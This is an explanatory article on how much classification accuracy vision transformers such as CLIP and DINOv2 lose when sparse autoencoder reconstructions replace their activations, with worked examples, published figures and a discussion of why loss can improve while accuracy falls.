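# Accuracy lost when vision transformer activations are replaced by sparse autoencoder reconstructions

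## What is measured when a reconstruction replaces an activation?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger network's activations, the vectors it computes between input and answer, as sums of a few learned features. Researchers train SAEs on image models because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while many SAE features respond to something a person can name, such as a national flag or a car crash. The rewriting loses information, and one way to measure how much is to put the rewritten activations back into the model and count how many more images it gets wrong.

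The test comes from work on language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and wanted the features to account for a significant part of what the layer does, as measured by the model's loss. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted reconstructions into GPT-2 small and GPT-4 mid-computation and measured how much worse their predictions became. In vision, too, the test checks how much the SAE's features capture of what the model uses. An SAE can supply hundreds of nameable features and still omit the part of the activation that the answer depends on.

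### Two image models and how they classify

A vision transformer (ViT) treats an image as a sequence of small squares. In the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the model cuts the image into patches and maps each one to a vector, the patch token. An image 224 pixels square, with patches of 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The model adds a learned code for each patch's position and puts one extra vector in front, the CLS token, which belongs to no patch and whose final state serves as the summary of the whole image. In the base size, ViT-B, every token is a vector of 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the token. Leaving out some normalisation,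 a layer computes

z′ = z + attention(z), and then z″ = z′ + MLP(z′).

The running vector z is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, so a change made at one layer can affect everything after it.

CLIP pairs an image encoder, which is a ViT in the versions relevant here, with a text encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes training on batches of 32,768 images with their captions. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its own caption and lowered it for all the other pairings. To classify an image, the experimenter puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the result as a text vector, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Zero-shot accuracy is the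 share of images classified correctly this way, and it is called zero-shot because the model was not trained on those classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 classes.

Averaging the text vectors over 80 templates, instead of using bare class names, raised ImageNet accuracy by almost five points. Two runs with different templates could therefore differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to the SAE. If both runs use the same templates, their text vectors are the same and only the image side changes.

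DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images without captions. It has no text encoder to turn class names into vectors it could compare with its output, so measuring its classification accuracy requires an added readout. *DINOv2* (2023) reports results for two readouts, both with the ViT frozen. A linear probe, which is a single trained layer that maps the output vector to class scores, gives the base-size model 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet. A nearest-neighbour test, which stores the vectors of labelled training images and classifies a new image by the labels of the K closest, gives 82.1%. *SINDER* (2024), a paper on repairing defects in DINOv2, ran the official version of this test with K at 10, 20, 100 and 200 and kept the best result.

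These readouts involve choices that CLIP's does not. The official probe may read the CLS token alone or also include the average of the patch tokens, and it may read the last layer or the last four. A probe on the last four layers still receives unaltered vectors from any of those layers that come before the replacement, which makes the drop in accuracy smaller. Retraining the probe on the altered vectors also makes the drop smaller, because the probe can adapt to the distortion. Its accuracy then measures whether the class is still readable, which is a more lenient test than whether the original pipeline still works. A drop in accuracy is attributable to the SAE alone only if the readout stays unchanged.

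### The sparse autoencoder

Let x be the residual-stream vector of one token, with d numbers in it. The usual SAE encodes and decodes it in two steps:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

W and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector f has n entries, one per feature, and each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

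‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the squared error. The second is the sum of the feature activations (an L1 penalty), and its weight λ sets how strongly it shrinks them towards zero. The penalty applies to all activations, including those the reconstruction needs, and Gao and colleagues note that this biases every positive activation to be somewhat too small.

They preferred a Top-K SAE for this reason. It keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output, sets the rest to zero, and trains on squared error alone, an idea that goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). With k = 64, each token has 64 active features. With an L1 penalty, the experimenter has to try values of λ until the number of active features is about right, and that number still varies from token to token.

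The average number of active features per token is the L0; a lower L0 means a sparser code. The expansion factor is n divided by d. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit, use a factor of 64 on vectors of width 768, which makes a dictionary of 49,152 features. Explained variance puts the squared error on a common scale:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²),

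where x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score zero, and a perfect one 100%.

### Splicing and its scores

Splicing means replacing the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction during the forward pass. It goes as follows.

1. Run the model on an image up to layer l and stop.
2. Pick the tokens to replace: the CLS token, the patch tokens, or all of them.
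3. Encode and decode each chosen token's vector.
4. Write the reconstructions in place of the originals and leave the other tokens alone.
5. Run the remaining layers and the readout, and compare the answer with the label.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, for example, trained their SAE on all 197 tokens near the end of a CLIP ViT and scored the result by zero-shot accuracy. Doing this for a whole test set, with and without the replacement, gives the accuracy penalty:

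accuracy penalty = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the spliced model,

in percentage points. A model that falls from 70% to 66% has a penalty of four points. If splicing happens to help, the penalty is negative.

The penalty means little unless the L0 and the dictionary size are reported with it, because a network that merely copied its input would have no penalty. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the width of the activation. At the opposite extreme, they describe an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token, which could reconstruct everything by giving each possible activation its own entry but would explain nothing.

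Many papers report a loss and no accuracy. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and it can move when no prediction changes. To put it on a scale, researchers run the model a third time with the activation set to zero and compute

loss recovered = (zeroed loss − spliced loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss).

In Prisma's evaluation of an SAE at the first layer of DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, the original loss is 1.885, the spliced loss 1.937 and the zeroed loss 7.271. The loss recovered is therefore 5.334/5.386, or about 99%. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a score of 80% for one MLP layer of a language model, although splicing raised the loss by only 0.008, from 1.970 to 1.978. The score is lower because zeroing that layer raised the loss by only 0.04. The percentage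 depends on how much zeroing the layer raises the loss, as well as on the SAE.

### Why squared error cannot stand in for the penalty

Squared error needs no labels and no second run of the model, so it would be convenient if it predicted the penalty. The trouble is that it counts every direction equally, and the later layers do not. Write e = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error and g(x) for some score that the later layers compute from the activation. For a small error,

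g(x̂) ≈ g(x) − ∇g(x) · e.

The change in the score comes almost entirely from the part of e that lies along the gradient of g. If the readout is linear, the part at right angles to the gradient has no effect, however large it is.

In a simple example, four images have activations of two numbers each. The cats are at (10, 0.5) and (−10, 0.5), and the dogs are at (10, −0.5) and (−10, −0.5). The first number might represent a bright or dark background. The later layers classify an image as a cat if the second number is above zero and as a dog otherwise, which is correct for all four images. Dictionary A shrinks the first number to 7 or −7 and keeps the second. Dictionary B keeps the first number and sets the second to zero, so the later layers classify every image as a dog.

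| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error per image | 9 | 0.25 |
| Explained variance | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| Correct after splicing | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Accuracy penalty | 0 points | 50 points |

B has one thirty-sixth of A's squared error and ruins the classifier. Training on squared error would choose B.

Something similar happens in CLIP, though the evidence is loss rather than accuracy. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of several layers with the same L1 weight. At layer 1, the SAE explained 81.7% of the variance, and splicing it in raised the loss from 3.414 to 4.521. At layer 5, the SAE explained only 76.8%, but the loss rose less, from 3.409 to 3.470. Part of this gap comes from the layers themselves, since zeroing the output raises the loss above 16 at layer 1 but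 only to about 5 at layer 5. Explained variance does not measure how much the rest of the model depends on the vector being replaced.

When Gao and colleagues held sparsity fixed and varied only the dictionary size, squared error and the language model's loss followed a clean power law. This relation no longer held when they changed k after training. At equal squared error, Top-K SAEs also increased the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did. For vision, it seems safest to use squared error only to compare closely related SAEs and to measure the lost accuracy directly in other cases.

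### Adding the error back

Some experiments run an SAE inside the model and cannot show a penalty at all. In a steering study the researcher changes a feature, say by switching off the one for sand, and watches the output. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, do this for CLIP and DINOv2, and before running the rest of the model they add the reconstruction error e back in. If f′ is the edited feature vector and x̂′ its decoding, the vector that goes into the model is

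x′ = x̂′ + e = (x̂ + D(f′ − f)) + (x − x̂) = x + D(f′ − f).

The reconstruction x̂ cancels out, leaving the original activation plus the edit. If the researcher edits nothing, f′ equals f and x′ equals x, so the remaining layers receive the original activation and the model's output for each image is unchanged. The accuracy penalty is therefore exactly zero, even for an untrained SAE with random weights.

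Adding the error term back is right for steering. Without it, a changed prediction could come from the missing sand or from everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the experimenter could not tell which. But with the error term included, the result does not show how good the reconstruction is. In the example above, adding the error back to dictionary B's reconstruction restores (10, 0) to (10, 0.5), and the model classifies all four images correctly again, although B still has no feature for the one number that separates cats from dogs.

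## How much accuracy is lost in published experiments?

The clearest published figure comes from CLIP, where inserting an SAE lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 68.25% to 64.82%. Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE, an SAE they trained on ImageNet and placed in the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Its reconstructions replace the residual stream after layer 11 of 12, on the CLS token and all 196 patch tokens. PatchSAE has 49,152 features, about 149 of which are active on an average token. The text embeddings came from ordinary CLIP and were averaged over 80 templates for each class name.

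Accuracy falls by 3.43 percentage points, or about 5% of the original accuracy. On the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, that would be a net increase of 1,715 mistakes. Using bare class names instead of the 80 templates lowers accuracy by somewhat more.

Lim and colleagues also switched off every feature, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the score for guessing among 1,000 classes. Of the gap between that floor and the original model, the SAE preserves

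(64.82 − 0.1) / (68.25 − 0.1) ≈ 95%.

Random variation in the choice of test images cannot explain the drop, since the standard error of each accuracy on 50,000 images is only about 0.2 points. A bigger worry is that the figure comes from a single SAE. An SAE trained from a different random start would learn partly different features and might lose a different amount of accuracy.

The accuracy that survives reconstruction depends on a small part of the dictionary. For each class, Lim and colleagues ranked the features by how often they fire on training images of that class. Removing the top features before decoding sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of random features, or of features common to the whole dataset, made little difference until the number grew large. These masked runs don't provide further measurements of the accuracy lost to reconstruction, because choosing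 features by the correct class gives the classifier information about the answer.

### Did the experiment add the error back?

The 64.82% in the PatchSAE paper may not be the accuracy of a model running on SAE reconstructions alone. In a footnote, Lim and colleagues mention adding a "reconstruction score" when the SAE's output replaces the activation, and they credit the idea to earlier work on language models. Stevens and colleagues credit the same work when they add the reconstruction error back, so Lim and colleagues may have done that too.

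The reported accuracies suggest that the error was not added back. With all features on, adding the full error back would have restored the original activation and given exactly 68.25%, but accuracy was 3.43 points lower. The run with all features off also suggests plain replacement. With no features, the decoder returns only its offset b, so plain replacement turns every token of every image into the same vector. The model then gives every image the same answer, which is right for one class in 1,000, or 0.1%. With the error e added back, each token would be b + e, and e differs from image to image. The 3.43-point loss implies that e carries some information about the class, so accuracy should have stayed above chance.

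Both results are consistent with plain replacement, though this is inferred from the numbers and not stated in the paper. The README in Dynamical Inference's *PatchSAE* code repository covers installation, training and analysis but does not describe the replacement step. Its January 2025 log lists a reproducibility test on a flower dataset and a minor error in loading ImageNet by class. An independent rerun of the ImageNet figure would be useful and take little work.

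Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on both CLIP and DINOv2, but they do not provide a second figure because their procedure adds the error back and never sends the reconstruction alone through the rest of the network. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), a study of how interpretable vision SAEs are, groups this work with PatchSAE as measuring the effect of SAEs on downstream performance, although Stevens and colleagues measured the effect of an edit.

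### Reconstructing the end of the image encoder

Measuring the accuracy penalty requires replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the model still has layers to run. The main evidence of this kind comes from PatchSAE, which leaves a single layer after the replacement. Some researchers instead reconstruct the image vector at the end of the encoder, where no attention or MLP layers remain to process the error. Others replace CLIP's classification method with a new classifier trained on the SAE's features.

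The best data on reconstruction at the end of the model come from Qin, Venhoff and colleagues' *Sparse CLIP* (2026). They took an SAE from the Prisma toolkit, trained on the CLS token of a CLIP ViT-B/32, and measured zero-shot accuracy with the reconstructed vector. This SAE is labelled "layer 11", like PatchSAE's, but Prisma counts layers from zero, so it sits after the last layer. The reconstructed vector goes through only a normalisation and a projection before it is compared with the text vectors.

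| Test set | Original (%) | Reconstructed (%) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 67.5 | 1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 53.5 | 52.4 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.4 | 28.0 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.8 | 76.8 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-S | 56.4 | 55.7 | 0.7 |
| Food-101 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 1.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 73.3 | 69.5 | 3.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 89.6 | 89.1 | 0.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 86.1 | 85.0 | 1.1 |
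| FGVC Aircraft | 24.6 | 22.9 | 1.7 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67.8 | 66.0 | 1.8 |

Qin and colleagues summarize the loss as 1–2%, which fits most of the tests. The exception is Flowers, where accuracy fell by 3.8 points. The SAE was trained only on ImageNet, which has many dog breeds and few flowers. This may be why accuracy fell most for distinguishing flower species and least for distinguishing pets. The loss measured on ImageNet may well understate the loss on other images.

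This SAE also needs many active features to achieve its small losses. Its L0 on ImageNet images is about 916, which is more than the 768 dimensions of the vector it reconstructs, so good reconstruction is not very impressive. PatchSAE loses 3.43 points with about a sixth as many active features. The two SAEs also differ in the base model, the layer and the tokens replaced, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 1.3 and 3.43 points is due to sparsity.

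The baseline in this comparison is probably mislabeled. Qin and colleagues call it OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and report 86.1% accuracy on Stanford Cars. Lim and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, and got only 53.45% and 66.46% on two halves of the car classes, even though choosing among half the classes is easier. The baseline is more likely a ViT-B/32 trained on other data. The measured accuracy losses are still valid, because the original and reconstructed scores are close on every test and must come from the same base model.

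Other work on CLIP's final embedding reports how close the reconstruction is. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* introduces an SAE that learns coarse and fine features together, and its headline result is a cosine similarity of 0.99 between original and reconstruction, with less than 10% of the variance unexplained. That sounds nearly lossless, but whether it is depends on the direction of the error. Two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.99 are 0.141 apart. Take two similar classes whose text vectors have a cosine of 0.9 and are therefore 0.447 apart. The reconstruction can change the difference between their scores by at most

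0.141 × 0.447 ≈ 0.063.

If the error points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, the typical change is about 28 times smaller than in the worst case, or 0.002. A change that small would not alter the prediction for an image that the original model classifies correctly by a margin of 0.02, but the worst-case change could. We can't tell from the cosine alone which case applies.

The same headline result has a sparsity of 80%, so one feature in five is active. If the dictionary is more than five times as wide as the embedding, there are again more active features than embedding dimensions.

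### Training the sparsity in

Qin and colleagues treat their result as evidence against adding SAEs after training, which they say often degrades performance. Lim and colleagues had described a larger drop, 3.43 points, as recovering the original performance with small reconstruction errors. The two teams differ mainly in what they compare the numbers with. Losing a few points may be acceptable to someone who wants to know which features a model uses, but any loss counts against the sparse version for someone who wants to deploy it.

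Their alternative is to make CLIP sparse from the start. They widen its final projection 72-fold, to 55,296 numbers, set negative values to zero with a ReLU, and train with CLIP's usual objective on 2.2 billion captioned images. There is no decoder, so nothing is reconstructed. In small trials, adding the ReLU without widening the projection lowered accuracy, and widening it helped only with the ReLU. An L1 penalty and a Top-K rule both did worse than the plain ReLU, perhaps because they forced the model to be sparse before it had learned much.

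At full scale, with the larger ViT-L/14, the sparse model reached 77.1% on ImageNet, against 78.0% for an ordinary model trained for comparison. It averaged slightly higher than the ordinary model on six general test sets (75.6% against 75.1%) and six fine-grained ones (81.0% against 80.4%). It was worse at matching pictures with captions, ranking the correct caption first for 59.9% of images, against 62.7% for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several subjects.

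This is a good result for sparse training, but it is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.9 points with sparse training and by 1.3 with the Prisma SAE, but the two experiments used different architectures and training data. The averages favour sparse training more clearly. However, the wide projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from those parameters or from sparsity. The 0.9 points are also a difference between two independently trained models, whereas an accuracy penalty compares one model with and without a replacement. A researcher who needs to understand a CLIP model already in use cannot swap it for a new one, so the accuracy lost with the SAE is still the relevant number.

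### Scores that cannot stand in for a penalty

Training a new classifier on SAE features is an even more lenient test than retraining a probe on the altered vectors. The classifier takes the feature vector f as input and never uses the decoder, so a poor reconstruction doesn't lower its accuracy. It also has far more inputs than a classifier trained on the original activation.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) ran this kind of test on several image models, using images that differ from the training data. DINOv2 did best. Top-K SAEs reconstructed these images well, but the type of SAE made little difference to classification. That would be expected if the classifier bypasses the reconstruction, so a model that scores high on this test can still lose much accuracy after splicing.

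Loss is the more common substitute for accuracy, and some reported losses are nearly impossible to interpret. Joseph and colleagues report results for Top-K SAEs on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32 at eleven layers, with 64 active features per token. The SAEs leave between 17% and 32% of the variance unexplained, but at each of the layers, the loss is 6.762 both before and after the reconstruction is spliced in, so 100% of the loss is recovered. By this measure, the intact CLIP model is barely better than guessing, since a model that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability has a loss of 6.908, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Setting the activation to zero also gives a loss of 6.908.

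The likely explanation is a missing scale factor. CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by a large learned number before converting them to probabilities. Without that factor, the probabilities are almost equal even when the correct class ranks first. The difference in loss between the intact model and guessing then shrinks to 0.146, so a change in many of the model's answers could change the loss only slightly. The 100% should therefore not count as evidence that splicing these SAEs into CLIP preserves its accuracy.

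### DINOv2

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no classification accuracy for DINOv2 with SAE reconstructions spliced in. Someone may have measured it, but the studies where one would look first don't report it. Researchers have trained SAEs on early, middle and late layers of the model, but they have mostly studied how well the SAEs reconstruct activations and whether people can interpret the features.

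Reconstruction scores vary widely. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of SAE on DINOv2's patch tokens and explained between 91% and 99% of the variance, depending on the type and the dataset. One type did better with under 1% of its features active than another with half of them active. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), the best of four SAEs explained 81%. That study covered the small DINOv2 model, including patch tokens with unusually large values and the extra "register" tokens added in a later version.

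Large values of this kind can make explained variance misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few huge activations put most of the variance along one direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly and gets credit for it. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w).

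In one model, an SAE explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If a single direction held 70% of the variance in some layer of DINOv2, an SAE that explained 90% overall could miss a third of the remaining variance, and that remaining variance might contain the class information.

Li (2026) comes closest to a splicing test in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed single features from DINOv2 at layer 6 or layer 11, ran the remaining layers and measured how far the output vectors moved. The SAEs at layer 6 had 552 active features per token and left 10.5% of the variance unexplained. But Li subtracted each feature from the original activation, so the reconstruction error stayed in the activation, as in the steering experiments of Stevens and colleagues. Li also did not attach a classifier to the output vectors.

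Li's results contain one hint that DINOv2 passes small changes on predictably. Li compared removing a feature with removing its nearest counterpart in a second SAE. For at least 98.7% of pairs, whether the two removals looked alike at the edited layer correctly predicted whether they looked alike at the output. This pattern may not hold for a full reconstruction, which changes every token at once and by much more than removing one feature does.

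*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one SAE on the CLS token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. It also reports classification accuracies, but these come from separate linear probes on the original token, so they don't measure the accuracy lost by using SAE reconstructions. In the early layers, the CLS token was very easy to reconstruct with few features but useless for classification, so an SAE could reconstruct it almost perfectly without preserving anything that helps identify the object in the image.

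Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, 2026) compared SAE features from CLIP and DINOv2 with human-labelled attributes, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They also checked whether the matching features responded when one attribute in an image changed. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, and medium-sized ones offered the best compromise. Neither test runs the reconstruction through the rest of the model, so an SAE could do well on both and still reduce accuracy when its reconstructions replace the original activations.

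## Why can the loss improve when accuracy falls?

In April 2024 Hugo Fry replaced activations in CLIP with SAE reconstructions and found that the model's loss went down. Fry had trained the SAE on ImageNet, using the CLS token near the end of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder. About 26 features were active per image, and the reconstructions explained 86% of the variance. Lim and colleagues, who used this SAE as their baseline, list the loss as 1.895 for the original model and 1.775 with the reconstructions. Fry did not report accuracy, so it is unknown whether the modified model also classified more images correctly.

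Lim and colleagues reproduced the result with an SAE trained the same way, which lowered the loss from 1.859 to 1.702. Their own PatchSAE, which replaces every token in the smaller ViT-B/16, lowers the loss from 1.962 to 1.885 but also lowers CLIP's accuracy by 3.43 points. The 0.077 drop in loss means that the geometric mean of the right answer's probability rose by about 8%, since e^0.077 ≈ 1.08.

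These losses are noisier than their three decimal places suggest. The original ViT-L/14 contains no SAE, so its loss on the same images should not change, yet it ranges from 1.753 to 1.927 across the runs Lim and colleagues list. They probably used different images in different runs. The improvement is still hard to attribute to chance, because near the end of the encoder, every SAE they trained with a sparsity penalty lowered the loss.

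### Fewer right answers at a lower loss

Cross-entropy depends on how much probability the model gives the correct class, while accuracy depends only on whether that class ranks first. Suppose a model chooses between two classes for each of four images, and splicing in the reconstructions changes the probability of the correct class as follows.

| | Original probability | Original loss | Spliced probability | Spliced loss |
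|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| Image 2 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| Image 3 | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 0.799 |
| Image 4 | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| Average loss | | 1.154 | | 0.780 |
| Correct | 3 of 4 | | 2 of 4 | |

The model now gets image 3 wrong, which adds only 0.2 to the loss. It still gets image 4 wrong, but it assigns less probability to its wrong answer, which lowers the loss by 1.4.

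CLIP's contrastive loss is further from accuracy than this, because it doesn't use the full list of classes. Fry gave each image in a batch a caption of the form "A photo of a {label}." and applied the loss that CLIP was trained with. For N images and N captions, let s_ij be the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, multiplied by CLIP's learned scale. The loss is

½ · average over i of [−ln(e^(s_ii) / Σ_j e^(s_ij))] + ½ · average over j of [−ln(e^(s_jj) / Σ_i e^(s_ij))].

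The first half of the loss measures how well CLIP matches an image to its caption. This resembles classification, but the only wrong options are the other labels in the batch. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, and to classify a terrier correctly CLIP has to score the right breed above all the others. In a random batch of 128 images, any given rival breed appears only about 12% of the time. An SAE that blurs two breeds together will therefore reduce accuracy more than the loss indicates. Fry saw signs of such blurring, since the SAE's dog features tended to respond to many breeds at once.

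The second half of the loss measures how well the model picks the image that belongs to a caption, which zero-shot classification doesn't test. If a batch contains two photographs of a tench, both have the caption "A photo of a tench.", and the best the model can do is give each photograph half the probability, for a loss of 0.693. If it gives one 70% and the other 30%, the average loss for the two captions is 0.780. An SAE that discards the differences between the two photographs therefore lowers the loss without changing how the model classifies either one. The published figures don't separate the two halves, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the second half.

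### Did the SAE throw away something harmful?

None of this explains why the loss should fall in the first place. Losing information usually makes a model worse.

A commenter on Fry's results suggested that the cause was a mismatch in the data, and Fry agreed. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images of every kind, while the SAE was trained only on ImageNet. Under this explanation, some directions in CLIP's activations would matter for the wider data but only interfere on ImageNet. An SAE trained on ImageNet would not learn features for those directions, so they would fall into the reconstruction error and be missing from the reconstructed activations.

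Fry also suggested, more specifically, that CLIP represents similar breeds by almost the same vector, and that the SAE's error, if roughly random, might push these vectors apart and make the breeds easier to distinguish. This seems unlikely because the loss for a single image, ln(Σ_j e^(s_j)) − s_y, where y is the correct class, is a convex function of the scores. Random changes to the scores that average to zero can therefore only raise the expected loss or leave it unchanged, so an error that lowers it has to be systematic. For example, the loss is 0.693 when two classes are tied. If the difference between their scores shifts by 2 in either direction with equal chance, the average loss rises to 1.127.

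The Prisma toolkit paper suggests that the loss can improve because SAEs remove noise. An SAE uses only a few features for each token, so it keeps the strong patterns that recur across images and drops small fluctuations that may not help with any task. In the paper's experiments, the loss fell with Top-K SAEs on CLIP's CLS token, and it fell more in later layers. It also fell in some layers of DINO.

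Lim and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty on ViT-L/14, and their results show that the improvement does depend on leaving something out.

| L1 weight | Active features | Mean squared error | Original loss | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,571 | 0.0000 | 1.927 | 1.926 |
| 0.00008 | 29 | 0.0026 | 1.859 | 1.702 |
| 0.0008 | 6 | 0.0069 | 1.856 | 1.693 |

With no penalty, the reconstruction is almost perfect and the loss does not change. With about six active features, the squared error is more than twice that of the default SAE, and the loss is slightly lower. In a wider comparison, *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on five image models and found that reconstruction error and preserved task performance also diverged substantially across the models, with a rank correlation of −0.70.

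The sparsity results fit data mismatch and denoising equally well, because in both explanations the SAE improves the loss by dropping something. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that splicing changes CLIP's confidence. Multiplying all the scores by 0.9 leaves every prediction the same but can lower the loss if the model was overconfident, and multiplying them by 1.1 can do the same if it was underconfident. A researcher could test this explanation by fitting the best scale separately for the original and spliced models on held-out images, then comparing their losses. If the improvement disappeared, the change in confidence would be enough to explain it, without harmful directions or noise.

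### Evidence from accuracy

If dropping the unneeded directions helped CLIP to recognise things, accuracy should rise when the SAE's training data match the test data. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues came close to testing this in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025). They trained Top-K SAEs on CLIP's CLS token, using unlabelled images from the dataset they would test on, and measured zero-shot accuracy with the reconstruction in place of the original vector.

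| Test set | ViT-B/32 original (%) | ViT-B/32 reconstructed (%) | ViT-B/16 original (%) | ViT-B/16 reconstructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 61.07 | 58.22 | 63.96 | 63.42 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 51.76 | 48.08 | 55.06 | 51.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 36.33 | 61.08 | 54.84 |

CIFAR-100 was the only test set on which any version of the reconstruction beat the original model. The 20-point drop in accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet shows how badly a specialised SAE can do. These results do not refute the mismatch explanation, because it was about the loss and Chatzoudis and colleagues report only accuracy. But the SAEs usually removed more useful material than useless material.

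The same paper has a method that does raise accuracy, by up to 4.12 points, and it would be easy to mistake this for denoising. The method keeps the original activation x and adds a multiple α of the reconstruction, less the SAE's offset b. In terms of the reconstruction error e, the new vector before rescaling is

x + α(x̂ − b) = x + α(x − b) − αe.

The offset b is close to the average activation, so adding α(x − b) moves the image's activation away from the average and exaggerates what is distinctive about the image. Computing that term does not require an SAE. The model also keeps the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct, because x is still part of the activation. The gain is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a reconstruction replaces the activation.

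Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better support for denoising in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*. They trained SAEs on ImageNet at the same place in CLIP as PatchSAE and tested them on 11 datasets. When they kept only the top 10 or 50 features for each class, accuracy rose above the original model's on EuroSAT (satellite images) and DTD (close-up textures). Neither dataset looks much like ImageNet, so an SAE that had merely specialised in ImageNet should have done poorly on them. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of noise. But they used the class labels to choose the features, as Lim and colleagues did in their masking runs, which gives the model information about the right answer. A fair test would choose the features without the labels, or use all of them.

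### Separating data mismatch from noise

Existing results for DINO partly test whether a mismatch in training data explains the lower loss. DINO was trained on ImageNet, without labels. If Prisma's SAEs for DINO were also trained on ImageNet, as its CLIP ones were, then there was no such mismatch, and the lower loss in some of DINO's layers would need another explanation, such as denoising or a change in confidence. At DINO's first layer, however, splicing raised the loss slightly.

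For CLIP, the obvious experiment varies both the SAE's training data and the test images. The two explanations predict different losses.

| | Data mismatch | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet SAE, tested on ImageNet | Falls | Falls |
| ImageNet SAE, tested on satellite images | Rises | May fall |
| SAE trained on CLIP's own data, tested on that data | Does not fall | Falls |

The last row is the most informative. A bad result on satellite images could mean only that the SAE has no features for them, regardless of what happened to the noise. OpenAI never released the images it trained CLIP on, but other CLIP models have public training data, and suitable SAEs exist for one of them. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* describes eight Top-K SAEs for a ViT-L/14. Both the SAEs and the model were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images. The SAEs have 32 active features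 per token and cover all 257 tokens at eight layers. The release includes reconstruction errors and a preliminary look at interpretability, but no loss or accuracy after splicing.

A researcher would need to train one more SAE on ImageNet for the same model, with the same layer, dictionary size and number of active features, and run both SAEs. Using LAION would also remove most of the duplicate labels, because its captions are mostly distinct sentences. A run that replaces the reconstruction error with random vectors of the same length would help check the argument about random pushes. It would also help to record accuracy wherever the images have labels.

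### When 90% means two different things

Papers often convert a loss to the percentage recovered, which can make a good SAE and a bad one look alike. For example, among the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP's MLP outputs with an L1 weight of 0.0001, those at layers 0 and 1 get almost the same score.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.412 | 3.414 |
| Spliced loss | 3.501 | 4.521 |
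| Zeroed loss | 4.339 | 16.305 |
| Increase from splicing | 0.089 | 1.107 |
| Loss recovered | 90.35% | 91.42% |

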